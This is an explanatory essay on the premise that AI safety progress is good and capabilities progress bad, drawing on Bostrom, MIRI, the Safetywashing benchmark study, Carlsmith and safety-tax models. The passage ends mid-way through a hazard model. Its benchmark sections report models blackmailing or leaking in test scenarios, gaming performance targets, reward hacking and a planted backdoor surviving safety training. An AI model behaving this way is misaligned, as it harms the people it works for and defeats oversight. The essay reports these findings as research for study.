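# Whether AI safety progress is good and capabilities progress is bad, and how that premise shapes judgements about labs

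## What the premise claims and where it comes from

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort progress in the field into two kinds. Capabilities progress lets AI systems do more tasks, or do them better or more cheaply. An example is a training method that produces a stronger model from the same number of chips. Safety progress means advances in knowledge or technique that make AI systems of a given capability less likely to cause a catastrophe. An example is a test that detects whether a model behaves well only while its developers are watching. Many of these people assume that, at the margin, safety progress is beneficial and capabilities progress is harmful, and this premise underlies many judgements about AI companies, their employees and their funders.

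The companies in question are mostly frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The main worry about their products is misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The best-known technique against it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind of output that people rate highly. RLHF also makes a model more useful to customers, so it is a little unclear whether it counts as safety or capabilities progress. The definition of alignment can also blur this distinction. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if alignment just means doing what a system's makers intend, a stronger chess program is also a better aligned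 one, because its makers intend it to win.

The premise refers to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The wording follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risk* put the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential on a level with extinction. A world where people survive under AI systems they can never again overrule would qualify. So would a world that permanently stops developing, since Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) counted permanent "technological arrest" as an existential disaster. This is why even people who want an immediate halt to AI research rarely want it to be permanent.

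### Three versions

The premise is a claim about signs. Write P for the probability of existential catastrophe, S for the stock of safety knowledge and C for the level of capabilities. Then the premise is

∂P/∂S < 0 and ∂P/∂C > 0.

A little more safety knowledge lowers P, and a little more capability raises it. Neither inequality gives a size, and this matters as soon as one research project produces some of each. If a project adds ΔS to safety and ΔC to capabilities, P changes by roughly

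(∂P/∂S)·ΔS + (∂P/∂C)·ΔC,

a negative number plus a positive one. The signs alone do not settle which is larger.

The premise comes in three versions. In the absolute version, all capabilities work is harmful and nobody should do it. In the relative version, only the ratio between safety and capabilities matters, or the order in which they arrive. The third version is a rule of thumb, in which capabilities work is presumed harmful unless someone makes a case for an exception.

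Suppose a team builds a tool that traces a model's false answers to their origin inside the network. Safety researchers can use it to catch deception, and engineers can use it to find training bugs and build stronger models. In invented units, safety (S) starts at 10 and capabilities (C) at 20, and the tool adds 2 to S and 1 to C. Someone who holds the absolute version of the premise objects because C went up. Someone who holds the relative version approves because S/C rose from 0.50 to about 0.57. Someone who treats the premise as a rule of thumb opposes the tool by default and asks the team how it knows that the numbers are 2 and 1.

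(The relative version is also less definite than it looks. Had the tool added 1 to each, the ratio would still have risen, to about 0.52, while the gap between C and S would have stayed at 10. Is that an improvement? It depends on whether ratios or gaps drive the risk, and nobody has a unit for measuring either.)

### Bostrom and the order of inventions

The relative version derives from a short passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He claimed that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with others, such as destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. He argued that people can still influence how fast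 technologies arrive and perhaps in what order.

He therefore recommended a policy he named differential technological development, under which people should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the means to attack. He considered an advance that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made it.

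The relative version of the premise puts AI safety in the place of defence and AI capabilities in the place of attack. Bostrom did not make that substitution in the 2002 text that gave this version its vocabulary. He listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, whereas most people who now use that vocabulary want to slow superintelligence down. He argued that its dangers were ones "that we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first nanoreplicators and the defences against them. Getting nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

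Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes through this passage line by line and finds the argument for early superintelligence far from obvious. If superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes the nanotechnology problem worse. He also wonders how far fashion decides what people count as protective, given that nanotechnology was the public worry of 2002 and AI is the public worry now. (He does not simply reverse Bostrom's verdict, though. He has come to find it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop its defences.)

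Nielsen's objection to the claim about bans matters more for the premise. A ban can help without stopping everyone, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never won a general ban, but they plausibly stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, so the public partly decides a technology's commercial potential. Some technologies also spread slowly once they exist. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, which the US government has used to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. If he is right, there are options besides changing the order in which technologies are developed, and demanding that people stop capabilities work is less futile than Bostrom's starting point implies.

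More fundamentally, Nielsen doubts whether "protective technology" is a usable category. A missile shield looks defensive, but it may tempt its owner to strike first by making retaliation less frightening. Some well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, and others that they are "obviously" offensive. Flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety are easy to classify, but the concept was meant to help with the long-run effects of new technologies, where classification is hard. He concludes that people should keep re-evaluating whether a given line of work is protective, and should get independent assessments from varied sources. It is reasonable to ask the same of AI safety research, where the people who classify a project as safety are often the people doing it.

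People have since applied the relative version in ways that Bostrom did not discuss. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it within capabilities work, proposing to speed up only the abilities that an AI system would need to help with alignment research. The post also raises the obvious objection that the weaknesses that make current systems poor at alignment research look a lot like the ones that make them poor at AI research generally.

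### The requests to stop

The bluntest statements of the absolute version come from Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares criticized an argument he kept hearing from researchers, that their work advances capabilities but is good on net because it advances alignment more. He thought most such work does more harm than good, mainly because some alignment research has to be done in sequence over many years, and faster capabilities progress leaves less time for it.

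That December, Rob Bensinger set out Soares's views at more length in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, under the heading "Capabilities work is currently a bad idea". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Soares did not believe that current capabilities work was likely to lead to a solution to alignment, or that researchers needed stronger models before they could look for a better path. He thought they already had plenty of models to study and understood them poorly. Bensinger reported that Soares wanted DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two other labs to pause capabilities work, or at least stop publishing it. Soares also thought each lab could do good by stopping even if the others continued. The essay also judges labs by this premise. It credits OpenAI with a clearer alignment effort than some rivals,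 but concludes that its overall effect is negative because its capabilities work outweighs everything else.

In 2023 Soares, in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked everyone doing it "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop. He exempted people who advance capabilities as a regretted side effect of alignment research. One commenter replied that every reader would claim the exemption, since none would think of himself as the villain. Soares had already conceded that some people would rationalise capabilities work this way, but he thought it worth asking the many others who made no such excuse. A job-seeker asked whether building web pages at OpenAI would count, and someone answered that applying existing AI was fine but that supporting a company at the frontier, even with web pages, was not.

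Soares's and Bensinger's position is better described as a very strict rule of thumb for the time being than as an absolute. Their requests concern the present, and both think humanity should build AGI eventually. Bensinger adds that never building it would forfeit nearly all of the future's value. He grants that stronger models would teach researchers some new things about alignment, and claims only that the harm is larger. Soares felt "much more positive" about certain theoretical research that might yield capabilities advances, provided that the researchers avoided publishing the dangerous ones.

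There is a decent argument for being that strict. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *A note about differential technological development* wrote that net effects are so hard to pin down that a researcher can reach any conclusion, and will want to conclude that his own work is good. A strict default puts the burden of proof on the researcher, who has that motive. The drawback is that some useful projects never start. A commenter on *Request* drew on the relative version of the premise to object that the "altruistic goal is to advance alignment faster than capabilities", and that delay for its own sake might put the future at risk to gain a few more months.

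### What alignment researchers think

How many people in the field hold any of this? In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research of its own, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, and Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, published the results. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two of the statements bear directly on the premise:

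- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents generally disagreed with both. They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see the two kinds of work as incompatible, so the strict view seems to be less common among alignment researchers than they believe. However, roughly two thirds of the sample supported pausing or slowing AI development. Berg later explained that this question was meant to find out whether researchers thought the current pace of capabilities progress was acceptable.

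The answers loosely fit the relative version or a mild rule of thumb: most respondents want capabilities to advance more slowly, but don't want that preference to rule out their own research. Soares would presumably have disagreed with the first statement too, since he has written that he does not oppose all alignment research that risks advancing capabilities. The second statement can mean that the goals conflict in principle or in practice. Neither statement covers the premise's actual claim, that capabilities progress raises the probability of catastrophe. Berg and colleagues' interpretation, which may be right, is that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work can hardly speed it up.

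The sample was also self-selected, because AE Studio recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong. It included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who have an interest in the answer. The company also surveyed about 250 effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and that funds much AI safety work), but reported these two items only for the alignment researchers.

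### Four questions that decide it

With safety knowledge held fixed, it is plausible enough that stronger AI systems are more dangerous. Most of the dispute is about what happens when nothing is held fixed. An extra unit of capability today also changes how much safety knowledge there will be when people need it, so its whole effect on the risk is

dP/dC = ∂P/∂C + (∂P/∂S)·(dS/dC).

If capabilities progress brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves researchers less time to prepare, dS/dC is negative, and the total effect of capabilities progress is worse than its direct effect. If stronger models are better to study, or can do some of the research themselves, dS/dC is positive, and a large enough benefit flips the sign of the whole expression. Both effects can occur at once, and the result then depends on their sizes.

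Safety progress can do harm if a safety technique also speeds up capabilities, or if it gives a company the confidence to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. The two kinds of progress may also be hard to separate. If almost every useful safety technique also makes models more capable, researchers can rarely advance safety without advancing capabilities, and a strict ban on capabilities work would stop most safety research too.

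## Whether research can be sorted into safety and capabilities

Applying the premise requires knowing whether a piece of research advances safety or capabilities, and quite often it advances both. For example, a method that makes a language model more truthful protects users from falsehoods, but it also makes the model right more often, which capabilities researchers want. In such cases, a judgement about a lab can depend on who classifies its research.

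### Counting only the extra safety

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a rule for such cases. They observed that intelligence can help or harm safety, since a smarter model avoids more accidents but can do more damage if someone directs it maliciously. They also gave examples of safety and capabilities work each advancing the other. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before developers adapt it to a task, makes models more accurate and also harder to fool. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety technique, can improve capabilities because users prefer smart models. (How much RLHF sped up AI overall is a separate dispute.) They split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advised safety researchers to work on the last two because accuracy is a capability.

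Under their rule, researchers report how much each method changes a safety metric, such as how well a model detects anomalous inputs, and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Only the safety improvement beyond what general progress would have brought anyway counts as safety progress. Any side-effect gain in general capability is a capabilities externality, which cautious researchers should keep near zero.

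Hendrycks and Mazeika stated the rule in words, but it is easy to write down. Let s(c) be the safety score that ordinary models of capability c tend to reach. If a method moves a model from capability c₀ and safety s₀ to c₁ and s₁, the extra safety is

D = (s₁ − s₀) − [s(c₁) − s(c₀)].

Suppose ordinary image models gain half a point of anomaly detection for each point of accuracy. A method that raises accuracy by 4 points and detection by 2 has D = 0, because raising accuracy by 4 points in any other way would also have raised detection by 2. A method that raises detection by 2 points without changing accuracy has D = 2. When Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted real ImageNet models, anomaly detection rose with accuracy, but some methods improved detection, and not just by raising accuracy.

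Someone who does not think capabilities progress is bad can still use this rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika denied that capabilities are good or bad in themselves, and they warned against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. The rule amounts to the relative version of the premise plus a measuring procedure.

But the procedure measures only what a method does to a model now, on a handful of tests. A discovery about how neural networks work might leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged this year and help someone build a much stronger model next year. The rule also needs a decent estimate of s(c), and in 2022 nobody had one for most safety tests on language models.

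### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, set out to estimate how closely scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) follow a model's general ability. They suspected that many of these benchmarks mostly measure general ability, so a company could improve its "safety" results just by training a bigger model. They call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as safety progress.

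An example with invented numbers shows how their method works. Four models take two capability tests and two safety tests, and a higher score always means a more capable or safer model.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −1.93 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.12 | 55 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0.12 | 50 | 80 |
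| D | 80 | 80 | 1.93 | 70 | 60 |

The method first rescales each capability test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominates because of its units. It then finds the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. When there are two positively correlated tests, as here, the weights are equal, so each model's capability score is the sum of its two rescaled results divided by √2. This score captures about 93% of the variation in the two tests.

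The last step is to compare the capability score with each safety test by Spearman's correlation, which uses only the models' ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. On truthfulness, only B and C are out of order, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. On flattery, the weakest model is the safest and the strongest is the least safe, so Σd² = 18 and ρ = −0.8. A company that wanted to look responsible would advertise its truthfulness score, which rises more or less by itself as models improve.

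Ren and colleagues did this with 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks. The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance, so one number summarised general ability fairly well. They then correlated that number with dozens of safety measures and reported the correlations as percentages, so the toy example's 0.8 would be 80%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
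|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal decisions across groups | 33.2% |
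| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench scores correlate with general ability about as strongly as scores on an ordinary capability test do. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

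The 40% threshold is a convention, but a sensible one for a sample of 26 models. If the models were independent of each other, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than roughly 39%, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Grouping together everything below the threshold is less sensible. Ren and colleagues called MACHIAVELLI's correlation low, but −49.9% means that stronger models behaved worse. For anyone testing the premise, a safety property that deteriorates as models improve is very different from one that is unrelated to capability.

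The choice of metric can also determine whether a research area counts as safety or capabilities. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common metric, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that always claims 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always claims 90% and is right nine times in ten. But the first has a Brier score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. A researcher who compared them by Brier score would mistake the second model's higher accuracy for better calibration.

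Some entries in the table are less damning than they look. Researchers use hard questions from GPQA and QuALITY in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. A stronger model naturally answers more of the questions, but that is little evidence of whether a given oversight method helps a weak supervisor catch a strong model's errors. Ren and colleagues replied that existing evaluations do not separate any such effect from plain question-answering ability. That may be a fair criticism of the evaluations, but it doesn't settle whether the methods work.

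### What a correlation leaves open

A low correlation is not evidence that a benchmark is good, because a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledged this and said the low correlations for the bias tests did not validate those tests.

A high correlation is also ambiguous. TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation with capabilities could mean that it is a capability test labelled as a safety test, or that truthfulness is a real safety property that improves as models get smarter. In the second case, capabilities progress makes models safer in at least this respect, which is evidence against the premise. Ren and colleagues did not think that such improvements make AI safer overall, because knowledge that is useful for weapons grows at the same time.

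Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. If four models scored 50, 51, 52 and 53 on a safety test, in order of capability, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but nobody could present a three-point gain as a breakthrough. A commenter called nostalgebraist raised a version of this point under the study's companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), arguing that a metric is open to safetywashing only if it rises a lot when capability rises. The co-author who posts as adamk largely agreed.

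Another commenter, shash42, raised a more serious objection. More capable models usually come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply, so a correlation between capability and safety may only reflect when the models were released. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation would turn positive even though the benchmark had not changed. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

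adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models and capability tests the researchers choose. He did not claim that they would persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and thought the method worked best on models trained in the same way. The post's own footnote has an example of how they shift: TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models.

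Later evidence suggests that shash42 was right to worry. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models declined to continue when placed partway through a misaligned course of action. Release date predicted the result better than model size. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku declined about 91% of the time, compared with about 76% for the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This is probably because Haiku had more recent safety training.

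Comparing models within one family reduces this problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models within two families, gpt-oss and Qwen3.6, on tasks that pressure an agent to hit a performance target. The larger model behaved worse in one family and better in the other. The paper's proposed explanation is that a stronger model is better both at gaming the target and at seeing why it shouldn't, and that the outcome depends on which of the two shapes its plan. Two pairs of models are too few to show which outcome is more common.

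### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The strongest models in Ren and colleagues' sample included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are now far behind the frontier, so their figures are best read as describing an earlier generation of models. More recent studies have examined newer models and, increasingly, agents, which use tools to take actions as well as answering questions.

Studies comparing capability with safe behaviour mostly find a weak link between them. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored how inclined models were towards dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, then compared the scores with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. It found a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety. Claude 4 Sonnet was far less inclined to dangerous behaviour than most models with higher ratings.

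Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a more careful comparison on models from 2024 and 2025. They combined a general-knowledge test with GPQA into a capability score and correlated it with three outcomes. The correlation was +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with good behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, and only +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. When they roughly doubled the number of models to about 40, the blackmail figure weakened to −0.16 and the jailbreak figure rose to +0.34, although neither change was statistically clear.

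Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks when they tested seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18 (+0.02). About a quarter of the random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Any claim that capability helps or harms safety therefore needs a larger sample than many papers have.

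They also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. In the blackmail scenarios, Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. This is probably the best evidence that safety and capability are separate, because if they were the same, equally capable models would be equally safe. The finding doesn't show what the companies did differently, and capability scores based on a test of static knowledge may miss the abilities that matter for agents.

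Benchmarks remain hard to sort into safety and capabilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks to see whether benchmarks with the same label rank models the same way. Capability benchmarks usually did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative, so more capable models scored worse. The pattern held for models from both before and after October 2024.

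One of their examples is BBQ, a bias test. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model. By contrast, tests of refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) clearly measured something other than general ability. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so improving one safety score can worsen another.

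A correlation doesn't say how much work it takes to make a larger model as safe as a smaller one. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by one independent researcher, tried to measure this. He modelled the effort B that it takes to hold one risk at a fixed level as B = a·N^α, where N is the size of the model. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. He estimated α on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

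- For false answers, α was −0.05, so a model ten times larger needs slightly less corrective training.
- For risky dispositions that a model states about itself, α was 0.48, or about three times the training for a model ten times larger.
- For sycophancy, α was 0.89, or nearly eight times the training, with too much uncertainty to say whether the true value is below 1.

Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Training removed it quickly when the trainers knew the trigger, but it survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes. He makes no claim about frontier models, and the exponents rose slightly among the larger models he tested. Still, his results make it hard to treat the premise's S as one quantity, because a technique may keep up with one risk while falling behind on another. In his model, the fastest-growing risk eventually accounts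 for most of the work, even when the average across risks looks good.

### Trade-offs and rising stakes

Some safety techniques make a model less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a reasoning model in which the more effective of two safety training sets also reduced general performance more. This loss is part of the safety tax, the extra resources or lost performance involved in building a system safely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a much smaller loss from another method. Adding synthetic documents to the data a model first learns from had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for this kind of side-by-side reporting.

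A technique's effect on capabilities can reverse as models grow. In earlier results that Canale collected, RLHF lowered the general performance of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and raised it for models with 13 and 52 billion. A researcher who classified RLHF by its effect on a small model would have been wrong about its effect on a large one.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat these trade-offs as a design problem in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans. An agent that asks before every irreversible action is safer but slower. A system that explores less during training is less likely to discover ways of cheating on its objective, but it also finds fewer creative solutions. They want researchers to measure the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can be made safer only by giving up something else, and then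 to push it outwards. A company that moves along the frontier only changes the balance, but pushing the frontier outwards makes more safety available at the same performance. This is very close to a positive D under Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule.

Shah and colleagues also list "improving AI capabilities" as a way to prevent harm from what they call mistakes. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out. A more capable agent might have known. The same improvement wouldn't prevent harm if the agent were pursuing a goal of its own or following a saboteur's instructions, so whether capabilities work counts as safety work depends partly on which danger a person has in mind. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, so if they are right, the overlap between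 capabilities and safety work covers the smaller part of the problem.

Even a strong positive link between capability and good behaviour would not refute the premise, because behaviour may improve too slowly for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, makes this argument in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March post on the blog Windows on Theory. He thinks more capable models are better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but that this improvement is not keeping up with the stakes. He lists dishonesty, adversarial robustness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training objective) among the unsolved problems, and says models are still far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require. He calls the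 graphs "fake" because he drew them from intuition, so they show his informed opinion rather than measured data.

His reasoning holds even if his graphs are wrong. Suppose a new model fails half as often as its predecessor, and people trust it with work where each failure does three times as much damage. Expected harm goes up by half, even though every alignment score has improved. Most of the benchmarks above measure only how often a model fails. The WMDP tests come closest to measuring how much damage a model could do, and on those tests the most capable models had the worst safety scores.

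## How faster capabilities progress leaves less time for safety

If stronger models can do more damage, it matters how much people know about safety when those models arrive. Safety research takes calendar time, and faster capabilities progress brings each dangerous level of capability forward without necessarily speeding up that research, so people reach that level knowing less about safety. This is the main argument that capabilities progress is bad, and it is why dS/dC might be negative in the formula for the whole effect of capabilities progress.

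Suppose researchers need three more years to develop a reliable test for deception, and companies are two years away from a model that can deceive its overseers. The test will arrive a year after the model. If a new training method brings the model forward by six months, the gap grows to eighteen months, even though safety research has not slowed.

The argument fails if companies could finish any safety project in a month by adding people and chips, because faster progress would then make them spend more without reducing safety. It also fails if danger does not rise with capability, because safety work would not need to be finished before AI reached a particular level. Few people who worry about AI dispute that danger rises with capability. It is more open to dispute whether safety work needs time that extra people and chips can't replace, though Soares's point that some research has to be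 done in sequence supports this.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, makes the time argument in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks developing AI safely depends on safety progress, risk evaluation (knowing how dangerous the next step would be) and capability restraint (holding back when a step is too dangerous). At each stage, people need enough time to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. Handing alignment research to AI systems would help a lot, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but the amount of time those systems had would still matter.

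He complains that critics of restraint often avoid this point. He argues that if someone accepts that slowing down a great deal might be the only way for humanity to survive, and still opposes slowing down, then for that case "our plan is to die".

Carlsmith favors rules that apply at every new level of capability over a single long pause. He also wants a way to approve the next step once a developer has shown that it is safe enough. A total halt could stop alignment research on real systems, which he considers the main use of the extra time, and he doubts governments could sustain one for decades.

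Even a perfectly enforced delay has a cost, because humanity stays exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith puts this background risk of existential catastrophe at roughly 0.1% a year. If superintelligence would remove all of it, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. So a risk of 50% that isn't falling gives no reason to wait, while a risk of 2% that is falling by half a point a year gives a good one. (He runs a parallel calculation for people alive today, some of whom would die during the delay.)

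He thinks alignment research could easily pass this test for at least a few years. He also applies the test to his own side, where some advocates talk as though restraint would be worthwhile even at a misalignment risk of 1% or less, or should last until somebody has a formal proof of safety. Neither position accounts for how fast the risk is falling.

Carlsmith concedes that real restraint carries several further risks. He worries most about concentrated power. He is fairly relaxed about a national agency that approves AI models without building any, as aviation agencies do with planes. But rival countries would struggle to find a neutral body they all trusted with the secrets of their best models. That pushes them towards a single international project, or towards one country with enough military power to enforce the rules on everyone else. Democracies that restrain themselves may also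 lose their lead to authoritarian states, which could use AI to make their dominance permanent. Clumsy restraint could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, and even competent restraint could create an overhang of unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability later.

Restraint would also become harder to maintain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power (compute) needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithmic research would probably slow during a pause, but it is far harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. He therefore thinks restrictions on compute could work for a few years but doubts that they could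 work for decades. He expects those few years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

What a country should do also depends on what its rivals do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Getting there first therefore lowers the risk by ten points if the rival is rushing, but the same capabilities progress raises it by forty points if the rival is going slowly. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, since a country with a cautious rival may have a selfish reason to be cautious too.

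Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint, but he allows that the harms of restraint could outweigh its benefits even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. He also rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety work and campaign only for a ban. His position amounts to a conditional version of the premise, in which faster capabilities progress is harmful as long as people would learn enough from a delay to justify it.

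### A safety tax that changes with capability

The time argument is easy to picture when safety depends on one missing test or one unsolved problem. How it applies is less clear if safety is an ongoing expense, usually called the safety tax. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing efforts to get developers to pay this tax from efforts to reduce it.

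In *safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt noticed that people sometimes talk about alignment as a problem with a solution, after which they could stop investing in safety, and sometimes as a tax that seems to go on forever. He reconciled the two by letting the tax vary with the capability level of the technology, so that a one-off solution and a permanent tax are both possible forms of the same function.

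Whether faster progress does harm depends partly on how the safety tax, the share of their budgets that developers must spend on safety, changes with capability. Suppose, using made-up figures, that developers are willing to spend up to 30%. If the tax is 10% at every level of capability, they can pay it whenever they reach each level, so faster progress does little damage. If it is 10% for today's models, 60% for models that match the best human experts and 5% beyond that, developers will cut corners at the expert level unless researchers first bring the tax there below 30%. Faster progress is then much more worrying before that level than after it, because it leaves researchers less time to lower the tax.

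Nobody has measured such a curve for AI, and even the theory is recent. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, observed that the tax was widely discussed but had not been formally characterised, and proposed a geometric definition. If a model represents safety as one direction and its capabilities as a set of other directions, the tax rate is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the safety direction and the space the capability directions span. The rate is 0 when they are at right angles, so that improving safety does not reduce capability, and 1 when the safety direction lies entirely within that space. This might help predict how much performance a safety technique sacrifices, but not how many months researchers need to invent it.

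### Gan's model of a single developer

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, makes the time argument exact enough to calculate the value of one more month. It models a single developer progressing from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between those points, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

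The hazard is the rate per month at which the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

- h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of capability F in the world for a month. The longer people use a model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.
- k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of each unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying it by speed, the capability gained per month, turns it into a monthly rate.
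- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains once researchers have applied it. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard, for the current model and for every later one.

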